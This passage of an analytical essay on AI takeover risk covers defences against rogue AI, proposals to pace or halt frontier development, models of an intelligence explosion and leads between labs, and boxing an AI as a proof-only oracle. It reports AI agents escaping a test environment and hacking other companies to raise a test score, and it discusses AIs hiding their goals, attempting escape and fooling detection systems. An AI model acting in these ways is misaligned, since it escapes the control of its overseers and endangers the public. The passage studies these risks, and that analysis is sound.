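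In computer security, the many-to-one problem has not given attackers a decisive advantage. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* describes how both hackers and defenders scan the internet for computers that lack the latest security fixes. The result depends on who scans better and whether the computers' owners act on warnings. Defenders have lost many times, but attackers have never had a general advantage. This record is encouraging about ordinary crime, where a company can restore its files and carry on, but less encouraging about an AI that could kill everyone, because people could not recover from even one such loss.

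The gradual route looks better if the first rogue AIs are weak. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons to expect this. An AI that knows its makers will replace it within months may prefer a small chance of escape to none. It may also overestimate its own strength, or want much less than control of the world. Each failed attempt would give defenders practice and governments evidence.

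A patient AI would give no such warning. It could show everything it can do and still hide what it wants. Christiano thinks AIs are unlikely to hide their abilities for long, because developers constantly train them to do impressive things and training weeds out systems that hold back. But he also thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for resistance.

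Defences can also become targets. In the comments on Critch's sequel, a reader who knew computer security argued that people can already build systems that are practically impossible to hack. Such a system has very few connections to the outside, runs code that nobody can change, and may use three separate computers that compare results and vote. Another reader doubted that this would work for an AI immune system. To recognise rogue AI, the system would need huge amounts of outside data and regular software updates, so it would be complex enough to hack. A clever AI might suppress the alarm, shield some computers from the pulse, or falsely signal that the emitters had fired.

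Both readers could be right, because they were describing different parts of the system. Engineers could make the emitters simple and very secure, but the software that determines when to fire them would have to be complicated. If people made that decision instead, an AI couldn't trigger the emitters by itself, but they would still depend on the same software to detect that something was wrong.

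## The case for agreed pacing or a halt

The gradual measures that Critch and Christiano favour may need more time to take effect than a race between AI developers allows. Some people therefore want companies and governments to agree on how fast AI may advance. Amodei thinks developers can manage a take-off safely if they slow it down and the leading states cooperate. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI think nobody yet knows how to manage a take-off, so every country should agree not to start one.

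They disagree mostly about what people can learn from today's AI. A slower take-off is safer if studying weak systems teaches developers how to control much stronger ones, but otherwise it only postpones the disaster.

### How much time each plan allows

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt ranked plans by how much political will they need and how much time they give people to make AI safe.

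- Plan A needs strong international cooperation. It allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled take-off.
- Plan B needs the US government to secure a lead of one to three years, which developers spend on safety.
- Plan C relies on the leading company to use its own lead of two to nine months. The company would quickly hand work over to AI systems, in a way that might be "janky", or improvised and unreliable.
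- Plan D is for a company that gives safety little support. A small team inside it does what it can with limited computing power.

A fifth plan, E, covers situations with even less political will.

If a thorough inspection of each new generation of AI takes six months, Plan A leaves time for twenty inspections, Plan B for two to six, and Plan C for one at most. Aschenbrenner's state project is close to Plan B, and the careful private project that MIRI imagined in 2017 is closest to Plan C. Only Plan A gives developers time to find a serious problem, spend years on it and still continue in stages. But it also needs the most agreement, so someone who prefers it has good reason to prepare for the others too.

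### From an open letter to a speed limit

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. One of the companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

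In an open letter, employees of frontier US AI companies urged the US government to back international work on technical tools and rules for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development", as MLex reported in *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) describes these tools as a way to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counts 1,224 signatories and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Endorsing it required little of the companies, since the letter asked for the means to slow AI development but did not ask anyone to use them yet.

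In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, if people used the time to work on alignment. When others called for a pause in 2023, he had seen little point in one, because the models of the time were too weak for people to learn much about dangerous AI from them. He compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. But he called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

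What changed his mind was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet by hijacking computers. He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of ongoing access as an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Banks sometimes work with embedded supervisors in a similar way.
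2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI soon did the same. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wanted companies to start setting standards together voluntarily, because passing laws takes time. Evaluators inside a company can see whether it follows its own rules, but not what a secret laboratory in another country is doing, so the third step would need some other form of inspection.

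The concern extends well beyond Anthropic. The same month, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, wrote a paper on the intelligence explosion with co-authors including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible American law. Companies would have to assess the risks of models they train or use internally as well as those they release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. According to InfoCom's Greek report on the proposal, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a model's training or use could also be blocked if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

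The most direct limit on an intelligence explosion is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to improve future ones. In the earlier example of 10 per cent gains, capability grew a hundredfold in 49 generations. With this rule, that growth would take at least eight to twelve years, even if designing and training each model took no time. With the 14-day wait that Anthropic plans to try first, it would take at least just under two years. But if each generation doubled capability, the same growth would take only seven generations, which a 60-day wait would spread over about 14 months. A waiting period therefore works best when AI improves in many small steps, and the law would also need to include a power to block a model in case the steps are larger.

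### Who sets the pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. Amodei's proposed law would partly address this objection by giving the government power to require tests and block models. Amodei also says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

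Mowshowitz doubts that the evaluators or tests will have much power. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he calls the promise of embedded evaluators excellent but writes that companies have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that the law could specify a risk report that would be hard for a reluctant company to game.

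Others think the approach is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts expect Amodei's law to leave the most dangerous advances untouched. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are too large to give up, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be safe, or of how he would notice if he were wrong.

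### Why Yudkowsky and Soares would not start

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, predict that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with something like today's methods and understanding. Developers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves as they want, but they can't tell from those numbers what it will pursue in new circumstances. An AI that passes every test may therefore have aims its developers never intended, and it may act on them once it is strong enough.

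They think going slowly doesn't solve this problem, because developers would still have to succeed on the first try. They compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the parts on the ground, but they often can't repair a mistake after launch, and space differs from the ground in ways they may not have foreseen.

Engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as NASA did when it landed Viking 1 on Mars in 1976. But NASA understood the physics of the flight well enough to calculate much of what would happen. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone understands AI that well. Amodei hopes that a year or two with current models would provide enough understanding. His case depends on whether lessons from these models still hold for much stronger ones, which nobody can fully check until the stronger ones exist.

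MIRI spent most of its history on alignment research, but by early 2024 it had concluded that this research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it made an international halt its main political goal. The pivotal act it had once imagined required a technical breakthrough and a team in a position to use it. A treaty requires governments to cooperate on an enormous scale, but it doesn't require anyone to align a powerful AI first.

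### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft of the treaty it wants. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts dangerous AI development until it can continue without risking a catastrophe. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe. Much of the draft deals with verification because the members would not trust each other.

The draft limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, it takes. States would ban training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP, as well as using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Developers could carry out smaller runs above 10^22 FLOP only under monitoring. Outside estimates put GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, so the ban would allow a training run the size of GPT-3's but not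 one the size of GPT-4's.

Inspectors can't easily count calculations from outside, so under the draft, they would track the chips. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, would have to move it to a registered site where inspectors could check its use. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so 16 of them running perfectly would take about two years to reach the 10^24 limit, and longer in practice. But they could reach 10^22 in about a week, so the cluster rule alone would not reveal small training runs. A hundred hidden clusters linked together could also, in theory, reach the 10^24 limit in a week. Inspectors would therefore have to follow chips from the factory onwards, which is easier because very few factories can make the most advanced ones.

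The draft would also have states prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as methods for training large models on scattered computers. This is probably the most intrusive part of the proposal, because enforcing it means monitoring what experts work on, which inspecting a data centre does not require. It also means protecting people who report violations.

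### A pivotal act without AI

In 2021 Yudkowsky knew of no way to stop other developers except by using AI. The draft agreement describes a way to do it without AI. He and his colleagues have not shown that governments will adopt it, but they no longer treat using a dangerous AI as the only hope.

A moratorium that held until people could build AI safely would be a pivotal act by Arbital's definition, because it would decide whether humanity survives. It would also be a pivotal process in Critch's sense, since many states would carry it out together. It would avoid several of his objections to a secret plan by one laboratory. Governments would negotiate the rules openly, domestic courts could review enforcement, and no company would need to hire people willing to attack its competitors.

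An agreement would not remove the need for force. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that if a country kept building a dangerous AI despite every warning, the others might have to destroy its data centre as a last resort. A country that had never signed would face much the same threat as under the plan to burn all GPUs, although it would know the rules in advance and could avoid an attack by complying.

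A halt also needs a way to end. If governments banned advanced AI for 20 years and learned nothing about alignment, they would face the same danger when the ban ended. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people might use the time to make human researchers more intelligent, in the hope that they could solve alignment. This would be slow, but a treaty would give researchers far more time than any company's lead would. Amodei's gold mine would be less useful to them, because the ban would stop them from building stronger models to check whether their ideas still worked.

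### What governments have agreed by December 2026

After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The two statements match closely, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House promised the next exchange would take place by November.

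Before Trump travelled to China in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. They wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways to test advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Bessent later said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

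These steps are useful, particularly the incident channel, which could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI for an attack by the other. But none of them limits how powerful an AI either country may train. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for pacing in September, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese state media accused Amodei of trying to hold China back and exclude it from global AI governance.

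Amodei's proposals give China some reason for this suspicion. He wants Washington to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, while seeking China's cooperation on safety. He argues that a larger American lead would give companies room to be careful. That argument makes sense for coordination among democracies, but the restrictions make global coordination harder, because China would have to agree to slow down while the United States was deliberately weakening China's position.

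In the United States, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary. Amodei welcomed it but warned that one company breaking its commitments could put the public at risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

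Binding rules have largely stalled in Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and may pass some, but the White House could resist, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Some want much more than pacing, including Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who has called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence. The world is still a long way from Greenblatt's Plan A, because the two governments have only just set up a channel for reporting incidents and are not close to inspecting each other's data centres.

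### Would an agreement hold?

Limits on computing power become weaker as algorithms improve, because developers can get more capability from the same number of calculations. For example, if efficiency doubled every year (an invented figure), a training run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP could achieve after four years what takes 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP today, which is close to the amount used to train GPT-4. After ten years, it could match a run a thousand times larger that used today's algorithms. Such progress is also hard to detect, because researchers can make it in a small, ordinary office.

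MIRI proposes restricting research as well as chips, and lowering the limits if algorithms improve anyway. Chip controls would help enforce the research ban, because researchers need computers to test whether a new training method works. But small tests would remain possible, and lower limits would give inspectors a larger number of ordinary computers to worry about. An agreement could probably delay algorithmic progress a great deal but not stop it, which is a harder problem for a halt meant to last decades than for Plan A, which would last ten years.

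Even if inspectors can detect cheating, members might still choose to cheat. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in the prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather everyone slowed down than everyone raced, but each does better by racing whatever the others do, so they all race. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that companies may have to pace AI development, but his statement alone doesn't change what his competitors stand to gain by racing.

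A national law solves this problem for companies in one country, because it binds them all at once and punishes those that cheat. No authority can bind the United States and China in this way. Proponents of a halt reply that the dilemma exists only if there is something to win. If a superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else, a government gains nothing by secretly building one first. This is a good reply if both governments believe it. But if one of them thinks it can control a superintelligence, it still has a reason to cheat, and the other has a reason to fear that it will. The draft's inspections therefore matter most for governments that accept the treaty without fully sharing MIRI's view of the danger.

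### What delay would cost

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Any delay would mean more deaths like his father's, and if a halt lasted several decades, most people who are now old would not live to benefit.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, an invented but not extravagant figure, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. That is 0.075 per cent of the world's 8 billion people, so a one-year delay would be expected to save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to reduce it by more than 0.75 points. These are small reductions for anyone who puts the danger at 10 per cent or more, provided that people can use the time to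 reduce it. The calculation ignores other effects of delay, including the chance that an authoritarian state uses the time to take the lead.

Amodei worries about that risk, but a pause that included every relevant country would largely remove it. Mowshowitz has asked him whether he would want such a pause, and suspects he would still refuse because it would delay the benefits to people.

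## How fast would the explosion go, and how long would a lead last?

Leads would not matter if every country observed a pause. Without one, anyone who wants to stage a take-off has to estimate how long the dangerous stretch will last, from AI that can replace its own developers to AI strong enough to decide the future, and how far the leading project is ahead of its closest rival. If the stretch takes three months and the lead is six months, the leader will finish before the rival begins. If the stretch takes a year and the lead is four months, the rival will enter the stretch four months after the leader, and both will have dangerous AI for the next eight months.

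Nobody has been through an intelligence explosion, so researchers have to model one. They often hold computing power fixed and ask how fast AI could improve through better software alone. This assumption fits a closed project, which can rewrite its software in secret but would have to get more chips from outside.

### When progress speeds up

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated such an explosion for the research organisation Forethought, building on an earlier paper by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. Software here means algorithms, training data and everything else that improves AI apart from more computing power. Software "doubles" when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same computers.

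Whether progress speeds up depends on a number called r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research put into it doubles. The total accumulates over time, so 200 people working for one year add as much as 100 people working for two.

Improvements get harder to find, so each doubling of software takes more research than the last. But once AI does the research, each doubling also doubles the number of researchers. In the simplest version of the model, software grows in proportion to total research raised to the power r, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers do the work, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long.

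If r is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last. With twice the staff, that doubling takes 0.89 times as long, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long, so progress slows down even though AI does all the work. If r is 1, the pace stays the same. This threshold expresses Chalmers's condition, that the gains must not shrink too quickly, in a form that researchers can try to measure.

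### A leader and a rival four months apart

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader's first doubling takes three months and that r is 1.2. The next four take about 2.7, 2.4, 2.1 and 1.9 months, so after about 12 months the leader has completed five doublings and its software is 32 times as good as at the start. A rival that follows the same path four months later has completed about three doublings by then. The leader's software was about 2.6 times as good as the rival's when the rival started, and it is now 4 times as good.

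If r is 0.8, the leader needs about 22 months for its five doublings. By then the rival has made more than four doublings, and the gap has shrunk from about 2.5-fold to 1.6-fold.

| r | Time for the leader's five doublings | Gap when the rival starts | Gap when the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 22 months | 2.5-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 1.0 | 15 months | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 2.6-fold | 4-fold |
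| 2.0 | 8 months | 2.7-fold | 10-fold |

A 4-fold gap means that, on the same computers, the leader's AI is as useful as four times as many copies of the rival's AI would be. That doesn't make it four times as intelligent, and the gap may or may not be enough for the leader to overpower anyone.

The lead in months is the same in every row, so if the leader stops for four months to inspect its systems, the rival catches up whether r is 0.8 or 2. A faster explosion makes a lead more valuable to a project that keeps going, but it doesn't let the project pause any longer before the rival catches up.

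The simple formula also exaggerates the acceleration, because it assumes that twice as many researchers always make progress twice as fast. People working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and share the computers on which they run experiments. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply the exponent by a second number, p, which is 1 in the simple formula, so that each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. Their median for p is 0.3, at which doubling the staff overnight would speed up progress by only 23 per cent. With r still at 1.2, the five doublings then take 14 months, and the final gap is about 2.9-fold instead of 4-fold. Progress still accelerates only if r is above 1, but p affects how sharply it does so.

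### Where the estimates of r come from

Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They start from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI for computer vision, the field that teaches computers to interpret images. There, each doubling of the number of researchers went with 1.4 doublings in how efficiently people could train a system. Davidson and Houlden then make five adjustments:

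- More efficient training also makes AI more capable, which is worth more than extra copies. This doubles r to 2.8.
- Developers also improve a model after its main training, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools. That raises r to about 4.
- In the past, researchers had more computing power for experiments every year. In this scenario they don't, which lowers r to about 3.
- Growing hardware also let researchers find easy improvements that only worked at each new size. On a measure that allows for this, efficiency doubled every 16 months instead of every 9, so r falls to about 1.7.
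- Returns will probably worsen as software gets closer to its limits, which brings r down to 1.2.

The result is only slightly above 1. One more downward adjustment of a fifth would put the median at 0.96, and progress would then slow down instead of accelerating. Several of the adjustments are guesses, and the starting figure comes from a different branch of AI, though Epoch's preliminary work suggested a somewhat higher value for language models. The wide range around the median is therefore more informative than the median itself. Davidson and Houlden give a probability of about 60 per cent that software progress would accelerate, at least at first, after AI took over the research.

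If r stayed at 1.2 forever, the simple formula would give an infinite number of doublings in about 27 months. Real software must have limits, so in the model r falls with each doubling until improvement stops. The model puts the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI that can fully automate AI research.

They reach this conclusion partly by comparing such an AI with a person. They assume that training the AI takes about 10^28 calculations, while a human brain does perhaps 10^24 in 30 years of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a gain of about 10,000-fold, and they think AI could go well beyond that with better data and learning methods. They call this part of the model a massive remaining uncertainty.

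### How fast, on these estimates

Davidson and Houlden assume the explosion begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but they expect software to improve only 2 to 32 times as fast as it did in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Extra researchers get in each other's way, and even very fast ones have to wait for experiments, which are the same reasons p is low. Surveys of AI researchers suggested speed-ups of roughly 10 to 28 times, but Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because weaker AI would already have found many of the easy improvements.

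They estimate that software had recently been doubling in usefulness about every three months. Eight times that pace is a doubling every 11 days. With every parameter at its median, their equations give about 12 doublings in the first four months, as much as AI as a whole would improve in a year and a half at the recent rate. A rival four months behind would only then be starting its own explosion. Most of this progress comes from the initial eightfold jump in pace, because progress barely accelerates during the first seven or so doublings, and r drops below 1 after that.

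Running the model many times with different values gave about a 60 per cent chance that the explosion would compress at least three years of overall AI progress into one year or less, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress ten years of progress into the same period. The chance of compressing three years into four months was about 40 per cent. For comparison, three years separate GPT-2, which could barely stay coherent, from the first version of ChatGPT.

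These forecasts fall between the extremes. Bostrom thought AI might go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, while Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms by more than a factor of ten. Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise against trusting the specific numbers.

Their simulated company never stops to let people understand what has happened or check that it is safe, an assumption that matters a great deal for a staged take-off.

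Suppose developers staging a take-off wanted two weeks to inspect the AI after each software doubling. Each inspection would take longer than the doubling it followed. Three years of overall progress amount to 24 software doublings in this model, so inspecting the AI after every one would take 11 months. A four-month lead would leave time for only about eight inspections. The developers could inspect after every third doubling instead, but the AI would then be eight times as good, by this measure, as it was at the previous inspection.

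### Is the loop already strong enough?

Davidson and Houlden describe what might happen after AI has taken over the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues asked whether AI's current contribution to research could already keep progress accelerating without more staff or chips. Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, the group that examined Anthropic's data.

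Their answer depends on the product of three quantities. The first is how much faster algorithms improve with more research. They set this at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much AI's capability rises as algorithms improve, which they put at 6.5 on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests. The third is how much a more capable AI adds to research effort. The product must exceed 1, so the third quantity has to be above about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

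They had almost no direct evidence for that last quantity, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff using a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, which is well below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required the same 16 points to make research about nine times as productive.

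The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Engineers also do only part of the work of research, so a gain in their work brings a smaller gain in research as a whole. Both errors make the loop look stronger than it is, which supports the conclusion that it was too weak on average over this period to sustain itself. But the average is a poor guide to the latest models, and Cunningham and colleagues think each point is becoming more valuable. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

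Other figures have also risen, though most of these come from the companies too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than the company's human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. The headlines of The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* give different shares, but both are high. None of these figures measures how much faster research as a whole has become.

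METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI, comes closer to measuring that. Even if the estimate is right, the loop could still be too weak to sustain itself, because Anthropic can also add computing power and staff each year, which improves its AI and so speeds up research. A company that sealed itself off with a fixed set of computers would lose that source of improvement. If the loop is as weak as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the company's progress would gradually slow, and a rival that kept buying chips would catch up.

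### Chips, experiments and slow people

The most important objection to a rapid software explosion is that researchers need computers as well as ideas. Epoch estimated that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by 900 but the number of computers stayed the same, most of them might have no computers to test their ideas on.

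How much this matters depends on whether good thinking can replace experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume that it can to some extent, since better researchers choose their experiments more carefully and run smaller ones. In interviews for *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of an intelligence explosion, AI researchers thought they would work only 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. But if extra researchers were useless without extra computing power, as extra taxi drivers are without extra cars, there would be no explosion on fixed hardware. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the question with data on wages and the price of computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

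New algorithms may also need bigger computers to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme model in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the hardware. If the hardware could support algorithms twice as good as today's, the first doubling would bring its full benefit and the second would bring none. They also offer a less discouraging explanation for Gundlach's finding, which is that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large computers because they expected to have larger ones every year. If researchers knew their hardware would stay the same, they might look for different methods and find them.

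An explosion could also stall partway through. Suppose training an AI consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would still take half as much computing power as before. Progress would come in a spurt and then stop until somebody improved the other process. Spurts are most likely where a computer can quickly check whether a change worked, as with making code run faster, and less likely where nobody knows until much later, as with a new design for the whole model.

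The Next Web reports that as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, people's ability to review it has become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a job can only speed up the whole job so much, because the other parts take as long as before. If writing code was half the work and now takes no time, the whole job goes at most twice as fast. A company in a race can remove this limit by letting AI review the code, but that is harder in a staged take-off, because human review is the reason for staging it.

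According to The Decoder, Anthropic thought in June that shortages of chips or energy were unlikely to stall progress, because the curves showed no sign of flattening. That is fairly weak evidence, since growth that will later level off can look exponential until shortly before it does.

The hardware limit can also loosen over time, because better AI earns money that pays for more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues modelled this wider loop in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to unlimited growth within six years. They found that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. A six-year explosion would be very fast by historical standards, but a laboratory with a four-month lead would gain little from it, because its rival would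 begin when the leader was only about a twentieth of the way through.

### How far apart the projects are

The leading companies looked close together in the spring of 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from Arena, a website where people compare two AI systems' answers without knowing which system wrote which. Arena rates the systems much as chess players are rated. In March, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek had 1,449 and 1,424. By the usual chess formula, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 per cent of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61 per cent.

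Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were also close behind. Stanford HAI reports that the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3 per cent in March 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. This makes it harder to stop all rivals, because shutting down a company does not remove the copies of its model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Such ratings are a poor guide to a lead in an intelligence explosion. Voters judge how good the answers are, and two systems can answer everyday questions equally well even if only one of them can design a better AI. The ratings also leave out models that companies haven't released to the public, which may be much stronger. This is especially a problem with a staged project, which would release nothing until it had finished its inspections.

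The ratings also don't show how many months separate two companies. Writers' figures for this gap are mostly judgements, such as Greenblatt's two to nine months for a leading company and Yudkowsky's three months to two years.

### What theft does to a lead

Theft can also erase a lead immediately. In the example with r at 1.2, the leader has made four doublings after about ten months. If a rival four months behind then stole a copy of the leader's AI, it would catch up without repeating the research that produced those doublings.

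After a theft, each side's speed depends on how many chips it has. A thief with half as many chips as the leader can run only half as many AI researchers, so by the simple formula its next doubling takes 3.8 months, while the leader's takes 1.9. The leader would build up a new lead, but would have less time to spend on safety while doing so. A thief with more chips than the leader would overtake it. Whether one successful theft could let China win the race, as Aschenbrenner fears, therefore depends partly on which country has more computing power to run the stolen system.

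A rival can gain a lot without stealing the whole AI. The leader's systems may spend weeks testing hundreds of ideas to find one that works, and an employee can describe that idea in a few sentences. The rival still has to train its own model, but it can skip the failed experiments. A closed project can reduce such leaks by employing fewer people and keeping them from changing jobs, but then fewer people can check its work.

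Chips are much harder to steal than software or ideas. A project that leads because it has more chips can keep its lead after a theft that would end a lead based only on knowing something its rivals didn't.

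## Can an AI be contained and still do something decisive?

Even a long lead is useless to a project whose AI can't affect anything outside its own computer. Containment makes an AI safer by limiting what it can affect, but this also limits what it can achieve. A system that can order equipment, run laboratories and write to anyone on Earth could do enormous good or harm before people noticed.

The trade-off is less severe when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a certain 200-digit number might take one computer decades, but multiplying them takes an instant, so you can check a proposed pair without trusting whoever supplied it. A contained AI could be both safe and decisive if people could check its answer to some world-changing problem in the same way.

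### An AI that only proves theorems

Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* explores the trade-off in a dialogue between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who looks for flaws in her plan. Alice proposes sealing the AI in a chamber on the Moon with a radio link for its answers, but Bob worries that it might learn to manipulate the radio waves. She adds three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware or about people, but Bob thinks it could work out a great deal from its own code. She then limits its answers to a few bits and controls their timing. She wants to ask which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI, and Bob replies that a hostile AI might pick the policy that helps a later hostile AI, so nobody could trust its answer.

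In Alice's final design, people choose a mathematical statement in advance and the AI tries to prove it from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, the standard foundation of mathematics. A simple program checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite, which burns hot enough to melt steel, then destroys the checker.

Bob agrees that this might work. If the checker has no bugs, the AI can't lie, because even a superintelligence can't write a valid proof of something that doesn't follow from the axioms. It can't smuggle out a persuasive message or a dangerous design either, since people see only one digit.

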